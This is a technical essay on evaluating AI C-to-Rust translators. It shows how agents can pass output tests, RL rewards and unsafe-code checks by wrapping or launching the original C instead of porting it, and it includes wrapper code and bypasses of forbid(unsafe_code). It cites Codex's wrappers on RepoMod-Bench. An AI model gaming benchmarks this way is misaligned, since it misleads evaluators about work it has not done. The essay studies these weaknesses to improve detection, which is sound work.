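Some researchers who translate C to Rust ban foreign-function calls from the start. The prompt in *Generative Compilation* (2026) forbids unsafe blocks and all foreign-function calls, including calls to the C standard library. Schesch and Ernst explain that translations for CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with prepared Rust interfaces, should also be idiomatic Rust without foreign-function calls.

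These rules are broader than the one in RepoMod-Bench, which forbids only calls to the code the agent must translate. A total ban on foreign-function calls also excludes real ports such as the translated bzip2, which still calls the C standard library. A ban on all unsafe code excludes drop-in libraries.

ACTOR's prompt for libraries has no rule against linking the original C. Schesch and Ernst require byte-identical output, tell the agent to reproduce the C code's bugs, and forbid changes to the C files. An agent could easily meet all three demands by linking the unchanged C. But the prompt also tells the agent to translate the code and to use safe Rust internally where possible, so a wrapper would go against its purpose.

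This does not mean that ACTOR's agents submitted wrappers. Some of their translations failed on unusual input that a simple wrapper would have handled.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark whose target languages include Rust, uses a separate checker that gives a zero to submissions that wrap the original executable. The checker also confirms that the submission is in the requested language. Vals AI does not publish how many submissions received a zero for these reasons.

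Its results from October 2026 show that agents would still gain from a shortcut that the checker missed. The top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 70.7% of the tests when it translated command-line programs into Rust, and the average across all 79 models was 21.9%. A working wrapper would have passed nearly all the tests. The source programs are in Python, Java, Kotlin and C++, so these results do not cover translation from C either.

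None of these reports measures how often agents link or embed the original C when asked for Rust. RepoMod-Bench has only one C-to-Rust project, the calculator bc, with 117,000 lines of code and 1,938 tests. Under the prompt that forbade shortcuts, three of the four agents passed none of the tests, and OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed 25.8%. So none of the four can have submitted a working wrapper, but nobody has reported what they would have done without the ban.

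## Why comparing outputs cannot tell a wrapper from a port

The tests that gave Codex 99.5% on RepoMod-Bench worked correctly. They checked only whether a program printed what the original prints, and the wrappers did. More tests of the same kind would not have changed the result. The reason is easiest to see in TRACTOR, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, whose output tests for C-to-Rust translation are some of the most carefully built.

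### How TRACTOR tests a translation

Okhravi and colleagues, who evaluate TRACTOR's translators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, store each test as a test vector, a small file that holds one input and the result the C code produces for it. For a program, the input is command-line arguments, text on standard input and environment variables. The vector can hold a pattern instead of an exact result when an exact match would be too strict, as with floating-point numbers. Some vectors also list the files the C program created, changed or deleted.

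A library needs another program to call it, so each library in the benchmark comes with a small test program called a harness. The harness names a shared library and a symbol in it, calls that function with the input from the vector, and compares the result with the expected one. For the example library `tiny`, the input could be the three bytes of "abc" and the expected result `0x024D0127`. The harness works the same way whether the shared library was compiled from C or Rust.

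Okhravi and colleagues use this to check the tests. Whenever someone proposes a change to the test set, the Test Runner tool builds the C projects and confirms that they match the vectors. The original C has therefore passed every test before any translator starts work.

They also had to decide what counts as correct when the C has undefined behaviour. Their rule is that "C means what LLVM does". LLVM is the compiler framework behind both Rust's compiler and Clang, the C compiler they use. If the compiled C always gives the same output for an input, the Rust should give that output too, even if it results from a memory error. For now, the automatic scoring skips vectors marked as undefined behaviour, such as an overlong label for `tiny`, and the evaluators look at those cases separately.

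### A wrapper that fits the harness

The wrapper shown earlier has a Rust interface. To replace a C library under TRACTOR, it would have to export the C library's symbols, which takes only a few lines per function:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn original_checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn tiny_checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32 {
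    unsafe { original_checksum(data, len) }
}
```

The `no_mangle` attribute makes the exported symbol exactly `tiny_checksum`, the name the harness looks for. Since the C function has the same name, the build script has to rename it while compiling `tiny.c`. The cc crate can do this with one more call, `.define("tiny_checksum", "original_checksum")`.

Such a wrapper would also have to pass TRACTOR's build. A translator can read the C source and its build files but writes its output to separate storage, so the wrapper would need to include a copy of the C. Okhravi and colleagues describe no rule against this or against build scripts, but they don't describe the build in enough detail to tell whether a crate that compiles C would pass. Test Runner is public, so anyone could find out by trying one.

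A wrapper might be able to compile the original C during the build, since Test Runner builds C projects as well as Rust ones, and Rust's compiler on Linux normally uses the system's C compiler for linking. Another sign is that Intel Labs' *IDEAS*, a translator that takes projects in TRACTOR's format, puts a stub C file and a "hybrid build script" next to the Rust it produces. Intel Labs does not explain what the stub contains, and the stub is not evidence that IDEAS calls the original C. Without a C compiler, a wrapper could still include a prebuilt archive.

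### The argument

C(x) is everything a test can observe when the original C runs on input x, and W(x) is everything it can observe when the wrapper runs on x. The input includes everything the program reads, such as files and environment variables. If the wrapper passes its input to the C code and returns the result unchanged, then W(x) = C(x) for every x.

An output test runs a program on inputs x₁ to xₙ and computes a verdict from the inputs and outputs alone. The original C passes because the tests treat its outputs as correct. The wrapper produces the same outputs, so it passes too.

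This argument holds for any number of tests, even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier results. Both programs receive the same first input and return the same output, so the tester chooses the same second input for both, and so on. If the tester picks inputs at random, the same random choices lead to the same verdict, so both programs have the same chance of passing.

Hiding the tests, as RepoMod-Bench does, doesn't help tell a wrapper from a port, because a wrapper calls the original code and can pass tests its author has never seen. Vals AI uses hidden tests to score its runs of ProgramBench, a benchmark of rebuilding compiled programs, and still needs a separate rule against wrapping the supplied program.

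Fuzzing, or automatically generating many unusual inputs, is a more thorough way to look for differences. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ACToR, a system built around fuzzing and unrelated to Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR. One agent translates the C program. A second agent writes a fuzzer that runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and looks for cases where their outputs differ. The first agent then has to fix those cases, and the cycle repeats.

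This works well on ports. On six small command-line programs, ACToR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 98.2% of the tests, while the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6 passed 94.7% without the cycle. But if the first agent submitted a perfect wrapper, the second would never find a disagreement. ACToR also rejects translations that contain unsafe code, which would catch a wrapper that links the C, but that check is done on the source code and doesn't involve the fuzzer.

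Output tests are still the main way to find mistakes in a port. ACTOR passed 325 of 338 TRACTOR cases, but only 230 when Schesch and Ernst turned off the step that compares its translation with the original C. They call such tests an "imperfect proxy" for correctness, since nobody can know everything the original programmers intended.

### How stricter tests select wrappers

Adding output tests rules out more faulty ports but never a perfect wrapper, so wrappers make up a larger share of the submissions that pass every test.

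Suppose that 5% of 10,000 submissions are wrappers, that wrappers never fail, and that each port has a 0.1% chance of failing any given test. A port then passes n independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the wrappers' share of the perfect scores is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ).

| Number of tests | Ports expected to pass all | Wrappers that pass all | Wrappers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
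| 100 | 8,596 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 3,493 | 500 | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 64 | 500 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 500 | 99.9% |

After about 2,943 tests, wrappers and ports make up equal shares of the remaining submissions. After 5,000 tests, the tester has removed more than 99% of the ports, all for real mistakes, and nearly nine in ten of the remaining submissions are wrappers.

The 5% and the 0.1% are made-up figures, and the result depends on several assumptions, including that all ports are equally likely to fail. Some ports may match the C on every input, and no number of tests will remove those. If one port in five is perfect, the wrappers' share levels off at about 21%.

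The calculation also treats the tests as independent, but real failures come in groups. When Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with OpenAI's Codex, it failed 84 of the 128 test cases for the signature program SPHINCS+ because it got only one of the program's hash functions right. Five thousand tests that overlap like this filter out far fewer ports than 5,000 independent ones.

Real wrappers can fail too. The Rust layer may convert an argument wrongly or export the wrong symbol, and a wrapper that launches the original program fails if someone has deleted that program. But the layer is usually much shorter than the code it wraps, so it has fewer places for mistakes.

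Finally, the table counts only perfect scores. If a benchmark reports the average percentage of tests passed, ports in this example get 99.9% and wrappers get 100%. That difference hardly matters unless someone keeps only the best of many attempts. With 19 such ports, one wrapper and 5,000 tests, the wrapper has an 88% chance of being the only one with the top score.

### The same comparison as a training reward

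Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes this kind of selection. In TRAVEL, Luo and colleagues' training method, the execution reward rises with the fraction of tests a translation passes, so a working wrapper would get the maximum of 1.

TRAVEL then compares the several translations the model wrote of the same C function. It subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes translations with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

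Suppose three ports each pass three of the five tests and a wrapper passes all five. The execution rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, averaging 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. After normalization, the wrapper scores +1.73 and each port scores −0.58. If all four had been equally good ports, each would have scored zero. Including the wrapper therefore trains the model away from honest partial work as well as towards wrapping. This example leaves out the separate reasoning score, which TRAVEL combines with the execution reward and which could narrow or widen the gap.

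TRAVEL's output format makes a wrapper difficult, though. The model gets a C function and returns its reasoning and some Rust code, with no manifest, build script or compiled file. The Rust could declare the C function in an extern block, but the linker would still need the compiled C. Luo and colleagues do not describe how they compile and link the Rust, but they record the C's outputs beforehand, so they don't need to include the C when they test the translation. If they leave it out, a wrapper fails to link and gets −1, the reward for code that does not compile.

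In principle, text alone can still be enough to make a wrapper. The Rust code could contain the C source as a string, write it to a file, and run a C compiler when the program starts. This would work only if the test machine had a compiler and allowed the program to run it.

Nothing suggests that a model trained with TRAVEL ever wrapped the original C, but the format prevents this, not the reward. An agent trained with the same formula could earn the full execution reward by linking the C if it worked in a directory where it could write a build script.

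### Would a proof help?

Tests cover a limited number of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes R2C2, a tool that compiles the C and the Rust to LLVM's intermediate code, which both compilers produce on the way from source code to machine code. An AI agent then tries to prove that the Rust refines the C, and the program Rocq checks every step of the proof.

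One program refines another if every behaviour of the first is also possible for the second. If the C has undefined behaviour on some input, it can do anything, so any Rust behaviour is acceptable on that input. A port that stops with an error on an overlong label therefore counts as correct, and so does one that shortens the label. TRACTOR's rule is stricter because it treats whatever the compiled C does as the right answer.

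Refinement cannot distinguish wrappers from ports either. Every program refines itself, so a wrapper that does exactly what the C does also refines it, and the definition doesn't depend on which language the code came from.

As it stands, R2C2 would still fail to prove a wrapper correct because of how it handles external calls. Kim and colleagues give it models of 49 Rust library functions and 29 of LLVM's built-in operations. If the Rust code calls any other function outside the program, R2C2 treats the call as undefined behaviour.

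In the wrapper around `tiny.c`, the compiled Rust contains a call to `tiny_checksum` but no code for that function. R2C2 would therefore treat the Rust as able to do anything. The C returns one particular checksum, so the Rust appears to have behaviours that the C lacks, and the proof cannot succeed. The agent could not solve this by adding a model of `tiny_checksum`, because it may change only its own proof files.

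A person could add one. With the compiled C on the Rust side too, both sides would run the same loop, and the proof would probably be easier than for a port. R2C2 would reject the wrapper only because its model is missing part of the program. Kim and colleagues do not report testing any wrappers, and they asked the translating model for safe, idiomatic Rust.

Proofs help with the selection problem because they can show that a port has no mistakes. Of 519 small programs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translated, R2C2 proved 486 correct within the input limits Kim and colleagues set. It reported counterexamples for 26 others and could not handle seven. Only three of the counterexamples exposed real mistakes. The other 23 arose because undefined behaviour in the C source had become ordinary behaviour in the intermediate code.

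In one real mistake, the C stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C processes only three characters. The Rust tries to process all of them and stops with an error. A tester is unlikely to try a string of more than four billion characters, but a wrapper would match the C even in this case, because it runs the C code.

If 486 of every 519 ports are perfect, the wrappers' share in the calculation above cannot exceed about 5.3%, however many tests someone runs. But these programs averaged 13 lines, and the longest had 154. Larger ports have more room for mistakes and are harder to prove correct. R2C2 needed an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 for each of the small programs, but two functions in a 312-line image library took it 12.6 and 7 hours.

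### Watching more than the output

The argument applies only to what a test counts as output, and a tester can observe other things. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to compiled code, reports any write outside a buffer even if the output looks normal. It would flag the wrapper around `tiny.c` when someone passes an overlong label. But both wrappers and ports can have memory errors, so it would not flag a wrapper that checks the length first, and it could flag a port that uses raw pointers.

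Running time is weak evidence of a wrapper. Okhravi and colleagues measure the time and memory each translation uses, and a wrapper's figures should be close to the C's. But they also want ports to be about as fast as the C, so similar figures would look like a successful port.

They also measure how many thousand lines of C a translator handles per hour. This could be more revealing, since the work of wrapping a library depends on how many public functions it has rather than its length. TRACTOR's largest project, a modified version of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, has around 100,000 lines. Someone should look closely at any translator that finishes it in a few minutes.

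A tester can also record the system calls a program makes. A wrapper that launches the original program has to start a new process, and one that loads a C library at run time has to open the library's file. TRACTOR already runs the monitoring tool Falco during its tests. Falco can report new processes, but Okhravi and colleagues describe using it only to track file changes. A wrapper with the C statically linked in would not show up in a record of system calls, because calling a function inside the same program does not require one.

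### Is identical behaviour enough?

Someone could object that the difference between a wrapper and a port doesn't matter, because if a program always does the same as the original, its users have what they need, whether the underlying code is C or Rust.

That is true for users who only want the outputs they get today, but they have no reason to ask for a translation because the original C already produces those outputs. DARPA's *TRACTOR* instead aims to eliminate the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C programs. A translation that meets this goal must behave differently from the C on some inputs.

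In a keynote at the NDSS security conference, Wallach (2026) describes a short C program that copies the password a user supplies into an 8-byte buffer and sets a flag if the password is correct. A long input overwrites the flag, and the program lets the user in. Even the correct password is one byte too long, because its eight characters need a ninth byte for the final zero. Google's Gemini translated the program into safe Rust that just compares the input with the correct password, so an attacker can no longer overwrite anything.

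A wrapper around this program would let the attacker in, just as the C does. If TRACTOR scored such an input under its rule for undefined behaviour, and the compiled C always printed the welcome message, the wrapper could pass and Gemini's port would fail. The port avoids that failure only because the scoring excludes such inputs.

Comparing outputs also cannot show whether a program has the safety guarantee that makes Rust attractive. As Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* explains, Rust code that compiles is memory-safe if neither it nor any of its dependencies uses unsafe code. A wrapper does not meet that condition because Rust's compiler never checks the C code that the wrapper calls.

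The objection is stronger when the C contains no memory errors. Kim and colleagues cite recent work in which a language model proved that compiled versions of real-world libraries are memory-safe. A careful wrapper around such a library could be safer than a port full of raw pointers, though the wrapper's maintainers would still need to know C.

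## What counts of unsafe code and safe interfaces catch

Calling a C function is unsafe by default in Rust, so a wrapper that links the original C should contain some unsafe code. The amount of unsafe code is therefore a natural second measure alongside the test score. TRACTOR counts it, and CRUST-Bench bans it in its instructions to translators. Counting does little to catch wrappers, and the effect of a ban depends on whether it is enforced.

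### What TRACTOR counts

The number of lines inside unsafe blocks depends on how the programmer wrote the code, because a block can hold one risky operation or a hundred harmless lines. Okhravi and colleagues count operations instead. They modified Rust's compiler to list every operation that needs an unsafe context, such as following a raw pointer.

Some of these operations are unavoidable, because a drop-in library has to accept raw pointers from C programs. The tool can't separate necessary operations from unnecessary ones, so Okhravi and colleagues want the counts to come with a description of what the unsafe code does.

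Exported functions are harder to assess with these counts. In a good drop-in port, an outer function with the C function's symbol and signature converts the arguments to Rust types, then calls an inner function in safe Rust that does the work. In a poor one, the outer function does all the work with raw pointers. Okhravi and colleagues write that telling the two apart cannot be automated and "requires higher-level reasoning".

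They saw at least one translation that only appeared to put an unsafe interface around a safe implementation. A team's translator had produced a safe inner function, but the unsafe outer function contained its own complete implementation and never called the inner one. Both functions were written in Rust, with no embedded C, so the translation was still a port. The test harness calls only exported symbols, so the safe function could have been wrong without failing any test.

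Rust's compiler warns about private functions that nothing calls, and TRACTOR includes such warnings in its automatic measures of code quality. The warning disappears if the function is public or if the code disables the check. Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations that disable checks for a whole project.

*ENCRUST* (2026) describes a system that first writes a safe function and an outer function for each function in C2Rust's output, then deletes the outer functions and makes every caller use the safe ones. The program can then no longer work without the safe functions. Deleting the outer functions can increase the number of unsafe operations, because a conversion that appeared once in the outer function now appears at every call.

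### Scoring three versions of `tiny`

To turn the earlier port of `tiny` into a drop-in library, a translator would add two outer functions:

```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn tiny_checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32 {
    checksum(unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(data, len) })
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn tiny_set_label(label: *mut c_char, text: *const c_char) {
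    let label = unsafe { &mut *label.cast::<[u8; 16]>() };
    let text = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(text) };
    set_label(label, text);
}
```

These contain three operations that need an unsafe context: building a slice from a pointer and a length, following the label pointer, and reading a C string. The drop-in wrapper has only two, the calls to `original_checksum` and `original_set_label`. A port in the style of C2Rust has 16, half of them in the label function, where every array access requires a pointer calculation and a dereference.

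| Drop-in version | Operations that need an unsafe context | Lines inside unsafe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Port in C2Rust's style | 16 | Nearly all |
| Port with a safe core | 3 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Wrapper | 2 | 6 of 13 (46%) |

The wrapper has the fewest unsafe lines of the three. The port with a safe core has a smaller share of unsafe lines than the wrapper, because its 15 lines of safe functions enlarge the total. Counting the wrapper's extern block as unsafe would raise the wrapper's share to 77%.

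The gap between the port's and the wrapper's shares of unsafe code widens as the C code gets longer. If `tiny` had a thousand lines behind the same two functions, the port's share would fall to about 1% and the wrapper's would stay at 46%. But adding unused safe code also lowers the share. If the wrapper contained the port's safe functions and never called them, its share would drop to 21%, below that of the real port. The translation that Okhravi and colleagues describe had one such unused safe function.

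TRACTOR's evaluators also read the code and rate it from 1 to 5 on six aspects. A tidy wrapper could do well on some of them. To get a 4 for unsafe code, for example, a translation must use as little of it as possible and keep it behind a safe, documented interface, which is how a Rust programmer would wrap a C library. None of the six aspects specifically covers leftover C. But Okhravi and colleagues advise evaluators to study the C first and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it, and evaluators who do that should notice that the loop is missing from the Rust.

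### Half of ACTOR's code is unsafe

Real translations have so much unsafe code that a wrapper would not look unusual. Schesch and Ernst measured the share of lines inside unsafe blocks or functions for several translators on the TRACTOR benchmark. They ran their own system, ACTOR, with the coding agents Kiro, Claude Code and Codex.

| Translator | Cases passed, of 338 | Share of unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|
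| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex | 244 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, single query | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 2% |

A wrapper like the one around `tiny`, with a share of 46%, would fall between the ACTOR runs. SmartC2Rust has the lowest share and passed the fewest cases. It translates a program in segments and cannot handle libraries without extra work.

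Differences in output size also distort these shares. On 38 small programs and libraries from real projects, ACTOR with Kiro and C2Rust both passed every test, and 38% of ACTOR's lines were unsafe, compared with 33% of C2Rust's. But C2Rust wrote about 9,000 lines and ACTOR about 3,000, so C2Rust's output contained more than twice as many unsafe lines.

Unsafe code sometimes made a translation more accurate. On the signature program SPHINCS+, ACTOR with Kiro produced Rust with 64% unsafe lines that passed all 128 test cases, while ACTOR with Claude Code produced Rust with 25% unsafe lines that failed 12. In those 12, the Rust copied only part of the data, such as 16 of 32 bytes. Kiro's version passed a raw pointer, which made all the bytes available.

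Schesch and Ernst also sorted the unsafe constructs in ACTOR's output by cause. They found 14,791 in 56,258 lines of code, or about one for every four lines:

| Cause | Constructs |
|---|---|
| Raw-pointer types in signatures and casts | 5,957 |
| Pointer arithmetic | 3,931 |
| Conversions of C strings and pointers | 2,194 |
| Preserving the C ABI | 1,648 |
| Low-level reads, writes and copies | 527 |
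| External calls | 208 |
| Everything else | 326 |

They attribute most of this to the requirement for drop-in libraries. That requirement directly causes the 1,648 constructs that preserve the C ABI, and raw pointers then spread from the interface into the rest of the code. TRACTOR's tool would give a lower total for the same code, because safe Rust can contain raw-pointer types as long as it does not dereference the pointers.

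Calls to the original C would be counted among the 208 external calls, but so are calls to the C standard library and to `thash`, a hash function in another module of SPHINCS+. The count therefore can't show whether a translation calls the original C, and an auditor would have to look up where each called function comes from. A complete wrapper would add a few calls to this row and remove most of the pointer arithmetic, so the total would fall even though the C had not been translated.

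A wrapper would have been an easy but unsafe solution for three of ACTOR's failed cases, which involved undefined behaviour. One C program passed a variable of the wrong type to `scanf`, the standard function for reading input. Another passed an out-of-range value to the number parser `atoi`, and the third wrote past the end of an array.

TRACTOR's separate assessment of undefined behaviour would treat reproducing it as better than silently changing what the program does, which Okhravi and colleagues consider the most dangerous outcome. A translation that reproduces it at least matches the C. They see stopping with an error as a competing option. A wrapper preserves the C's behaviour, including any that is undefined, so it would fall in the middle of this scale.

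### CRUST-Bench asks for safe Rust

The share of unsafe code is more informative when the task does not require any. When ACTOR used Kiro, only 1% of the lines it wrote on CRUST-Bench were unsafe, compared with 50% on TRACTOR. CRUST-Bench's tests are written in Rust and call Rust functions, so the translation needs no C interface.

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 C projects averaging 958 lines, each with a handwritten Rust interface. The interface consists of type definitions and function signatures, with placeholders for the function bodies. In one project, a C function that looks up a key in a tree takes the key as an untyped pointer and a length, while the Rust signature takes a vector of bytes and returns an `Option`. A translation succeeds if it keeps to the interface, compiles and passes all the tests.

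A safe signature restricts a function's callers but not its body. For example, the port and the wrapper of `tiny` have the same safe signatures. Rust's libraries depend on this freedom to put carefully checked unsafe code inside safe functions, where callers never see it.

Programmers deliberately build safe interfaces over C, and agents now do too. *Crustify* (2026) presents a system that generates safe Rust bindings for whole C repositories. One of its bindings replaces `git_strarray`, libgit2's C type for a list of strings, with a view over ordinary Rust strings, while the C library still runs the underlying code.

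CRUST-Bench's interfaces make wrapping more work because half of their functions return types defined by the project, which a wrapper would have to convert to and from their C forms.

The prompt forbids foreign-function calls, "such as the libc library", and unsafe blocks. The prompts for repairing failed translations repeat the ban on foreign-function calls and require safe Rust. Khatry and colleagues found that direct instructions like "do not use libc" worked better than a general request for safe code.

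A translation can break the rule without automatically failing. Khatry and colleagues count uses of `unsafe` together with unstable language features, and note that these need not stop a project from building. Such problems were rare. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate, with 6% of projects affected on its first attempts and none after repair. The README for their code describes scripts for translating, building and repairing projects, but doesn't mention a search for extern blocks or unsafe code. The ban therefore seems to depend on the prompt, and some unsafe code gets through, since 1% of the lines in ACTOR's translations are unsafe.

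When a model gets a single query, as in TRAVEL, it returns only Rust source files, which makes it difficult to wrap the original C. The Rust code could still call the C standard library, which Rust programs on Linux normally link anyway.

CRUST-Bench's tests can also catch wrapped C by accident, because the people who adapted them to Rust sometimes specified results that the original C never produces. For example, a configuration library in C prints a newline after each entry, but the Rust test expects none. On TRACTOR, by contrast, the original C passes every test by construction.

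Schesch and Ernst excluded 13 projects whose tests no translation could pass. Of the remaining 87, ACTOR passed 56 without seeing the tests and 82 with them. In 21 of the 26 projects it passed only after seeing the tests, nobody could have derived the expected result from the C source. A wrapper that returned the C's results unchanged would probably fail most of those 21 too. A port can be made to pass the tests, and so can a wrapper, with a few lines of Rust that correct the result.

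### Turning the ban into a build error

Rust's compiler can enforce a ban on unsafe code through a check called `unsafe_code`, which is off by default. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate makes every violation a build error. Code further down cannot switch the check off, though it could under the weaker setting `deny`.

Intel's translator IDEAS uses this setting. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, puts the line for it at the top of every translated module. A model that controlled the whole file could delete that line. If the model writes an unsafe block, the build fails and IDEAS prompts the model to try again.

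The setting also covers extern blocks, which closes a gap in TRACTOR's kind of count. Rust lets programmers mark a foreign function as safe to call:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    safe fn tiny_checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}

pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    tiny_checksum(data.as_ptr(), data.len())
}
```

The call no longer needs an unsafe block. With both functions marked `safe`, the first wrapper around `tiny`, the one with a Rust interface, would contain no operation that needs an unsafe context, so its count would be zero unless the tool also counted extern blocks. Whoever writes `safe` in the declaration is promising that the function is safe to call. That promise would be false here, because the C code will read from any address it receives, but the compiler accepts the declaration anyway.

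Rust's design document for `unsafe extern` blocks specifies that they trigger the `unsafe_code` check in every edition, with no exception for functions marked safe. Rust's source code includes a test for this, in which the compiler reports "usage of an `unsafe extern` block" as an error.

Editions before 2024 also allow an extern block without the word `unsafe`, and such a block does not trigger the check. According to Rust's *External blocks*, however, only a block marked `unsafe` may contain functions marked safe. The possible combinations are:

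| Declaration of the C function | Allowed under `forbid(unsafe_code)` | Callable without an unsafe block |
|---|---|---|
| In `unsafe extern`, not marked safe | No | No |
| In `unsafe extern`, marked safe | No | Yes |
| In plain `extern`, older editions only | Yes | No |

No row has "Yes" in both columns. A crate with this setting therefore cannot both declare a C function and call it.

The setting would suit CRUST-Bench, whose interfaces are all safe. If the testers added it to each project's library before building, a translation with an unsafe block or an `unsafe extern` block would fail to compile. The setting would not affect the benchmark's test files, some of which contain unsafe code, because they are separate programs.

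The check does not suit a complete drop-in library. Rust's documentation says it reports `no_mangle` and `export_name`, and a translator needs one of these to give a Rust function the same symbol as the C function it replaces. Even the good port of `tiny` would fail to build once its two outer functions were added. IDEAS avoids this problem by keeping the C-compatible functions separate from the safe code.

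### What the setting leaves out

The ban applies to one crate at a time. Suppose a translator puts the whole wrapper, including `tiny.c` and the build script, into a second crate named `tiny_core`. The main crate then needs only two lines:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
pub use tiny_core::{checksum, set_label};
```

This crate builds without errors. It has no unsafe operations or extern blocks, and its interface is completely safe, but every call still ends up running the original C code. The line in the main crate does not check dependencies, so someone has to inspect them separately.

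The setting doesn't necessarily cover all the code in a single package either. St (2024), in *Replace `unsafe` with `unsafe_code`, because `unsafe` is not a lint*, corrected a Rust design document that lists as a drawback that such lines do not extend to a package's tests, examples and benchmarks, or to other packages in the same workspace. A build script is also compiled as a separate program. `tiny`'s build script contains no unsafe code anyway, because running a C compiler is a safe operation in Rust.

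Starting another program is also safe Rust, so a wrapper that launches the original as a child process would compile unchanged under `forbid(unsafe_code)` and score zero on every count of unsafe code. Codex's five wrappers on RepoMod-Bench worked this way, and a ban on unsafe code would not have stopped this method in a Rust translation.

A translation can also follow the ban on unsafe code without using loopholes and still not work. Intel used IDEAS to translate libgit2 and an example command-line program, about 112,000 lines of C, into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. Intel deliberately left out the existing tests during translation. The result compiled and `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. Some functions for working with files were only stubs.

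A developer using a coding agent fixed these problems in about eight hours, at an additional cost of about $6.50. `git blame` had crashed because the code compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. Both the faulty line and its correction are safe Rust, so only running the program could reveal the mistake.

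## Translation pipelines that keep the C linked on purpose

A half-translated program can run only if the remaining C stays linked to the new Rust. Several translators rely on this link to replace one function at a time and test the mixed program after each replacement, which shows which function to look at when a test fails. The mixed program, called a hybrid build, can contain the same extern blocks, build scripts and compiled C that a wrapper does.

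### One function through SACTOR

*SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that splits a C program into types, global variables and functions. It translates each item after the items it depends on, and stops with an error if the dependencies are circular.

SACTOR's worked example is a short program that reads a number from the command line. The program's `atoi` function turns text such as "42" into an integer, and `main` calls it and prints the result. SACTOR starts with `atoi` because `main` depends on it.

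A language model writes a Rust `atoi` that keeps the C signature, including the raw pointer. SACTOR compiles it into a shared library and rebuilds the C program so that `main` calls the Rust version. It then runs the project's tests on the whole program while a macro logs the arguments and return value of every call to `atoi`. If a test fails, the model gets this log and tries again, up to six attempts.

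Once both functions have passed, SACTOR combines them into an all-Rust program that still uses unsafe code, which a second round removes. The new `atoi` takes a Rust string, which C code cannot pass, so SACTOR generates a small function that converts between the C and Rust types. It links this function and the new `atoi` to the C program, using the C `main` again, and runs the same tests.

| Stage | Language of `main` | Language of `atoi` |
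|---|---|---|
| Original program | C | C |
| First test of `atoi` | C | Rust with raw pointers |
| Combined program after round one | Rust with an unsafe block | Rust with raw pointers |
| Second test of `atoi` | C | Safe Rust behind a conversion function |
| Finished program | Safe Rust | Safe Rust |

The finished program contains none of the original C. It also behaves slightly differently from the C, which a wrapper would have avoided. The final `atoi` skips every character that Unicode classes as white space, while the C version skips only six. For a non-breaking space followed by a 5, the C returns 0 and the Rust returns 5.

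Many programs never reach the last row of the table. On 50 projects from CRUST-Bench, SACTOR with GPT-4o translated 788 of 966 functions in the first round and completed 32 projects, but only eight of those 32 completed the second round. The 18 projects that did not complete the first round would still need C for their missing functions in order to work.

### One function through IDEAS

Intel's translator IDEAS also works through a program in dependency order, but it requires safe Rust from the start. In the example library `tiny`, it could begin with the helper `adler_step`, which `tiny_checksum` calls once per byte.

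According to Intel Labs, IDEAS creates three crates for each program or library. One contains the safe translation, and another contains C-compatible outer functions. The third, whose name ends in `-sys`, contains the remaining C and the hybrid build script that links it. For `tiny`, this third crate would start with all of `tiny.c`.

The model first writes a safe `adler_step` that takes three numbers and returns two, as in the port shown earlier. The C code, however, passes pointers to the two sums. IDEAS therefore has bindgen generate an outer function with the exact C-compatible signature and an empty body. The model fills in the body, and IDEAS rejects the answer if even one byte of the signature has changed. The result could look like this:

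```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn adler_step(s1: *mut u32, s2: *mut u32, byte: u8) {
    let (a, b) = tiny_rs::adler_step(unsafe { *s1 }, unsafe { *s2 }, byte);
    unsafe {
        *s1 = a;
        *s2 = b;
    }
}
```

This function replaces the C version of `adler_step` in the build. For the input "abc", the C loop in `tiny_checksum` now calls Rust three times. If the tests pass, IDEAS keeps the translation and goes on to the next function. If they fail, it translates `adler_step` again from scratch.

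`tiny_checksum` is next. Its safe translation calls the safe `adler_step` directly, so once it passes, computing a checksum no longer runs any C from the project. Once the safe translation of `tiny_set_label` has also passed, IDEAS can drop the C file.

Intel accepts unsafe code in the outer functions only during the translation. The last step removes those functions, after which C programs can no longer call the library. A drop-in replacement would have to keep the outer functions.

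Giving the model test results during translation helps. On 80 projects from TRACTOR's second set, these results raised the number of translations that passed all their tests from 63 to 70 for GPT-5.4 and from 73 to 75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

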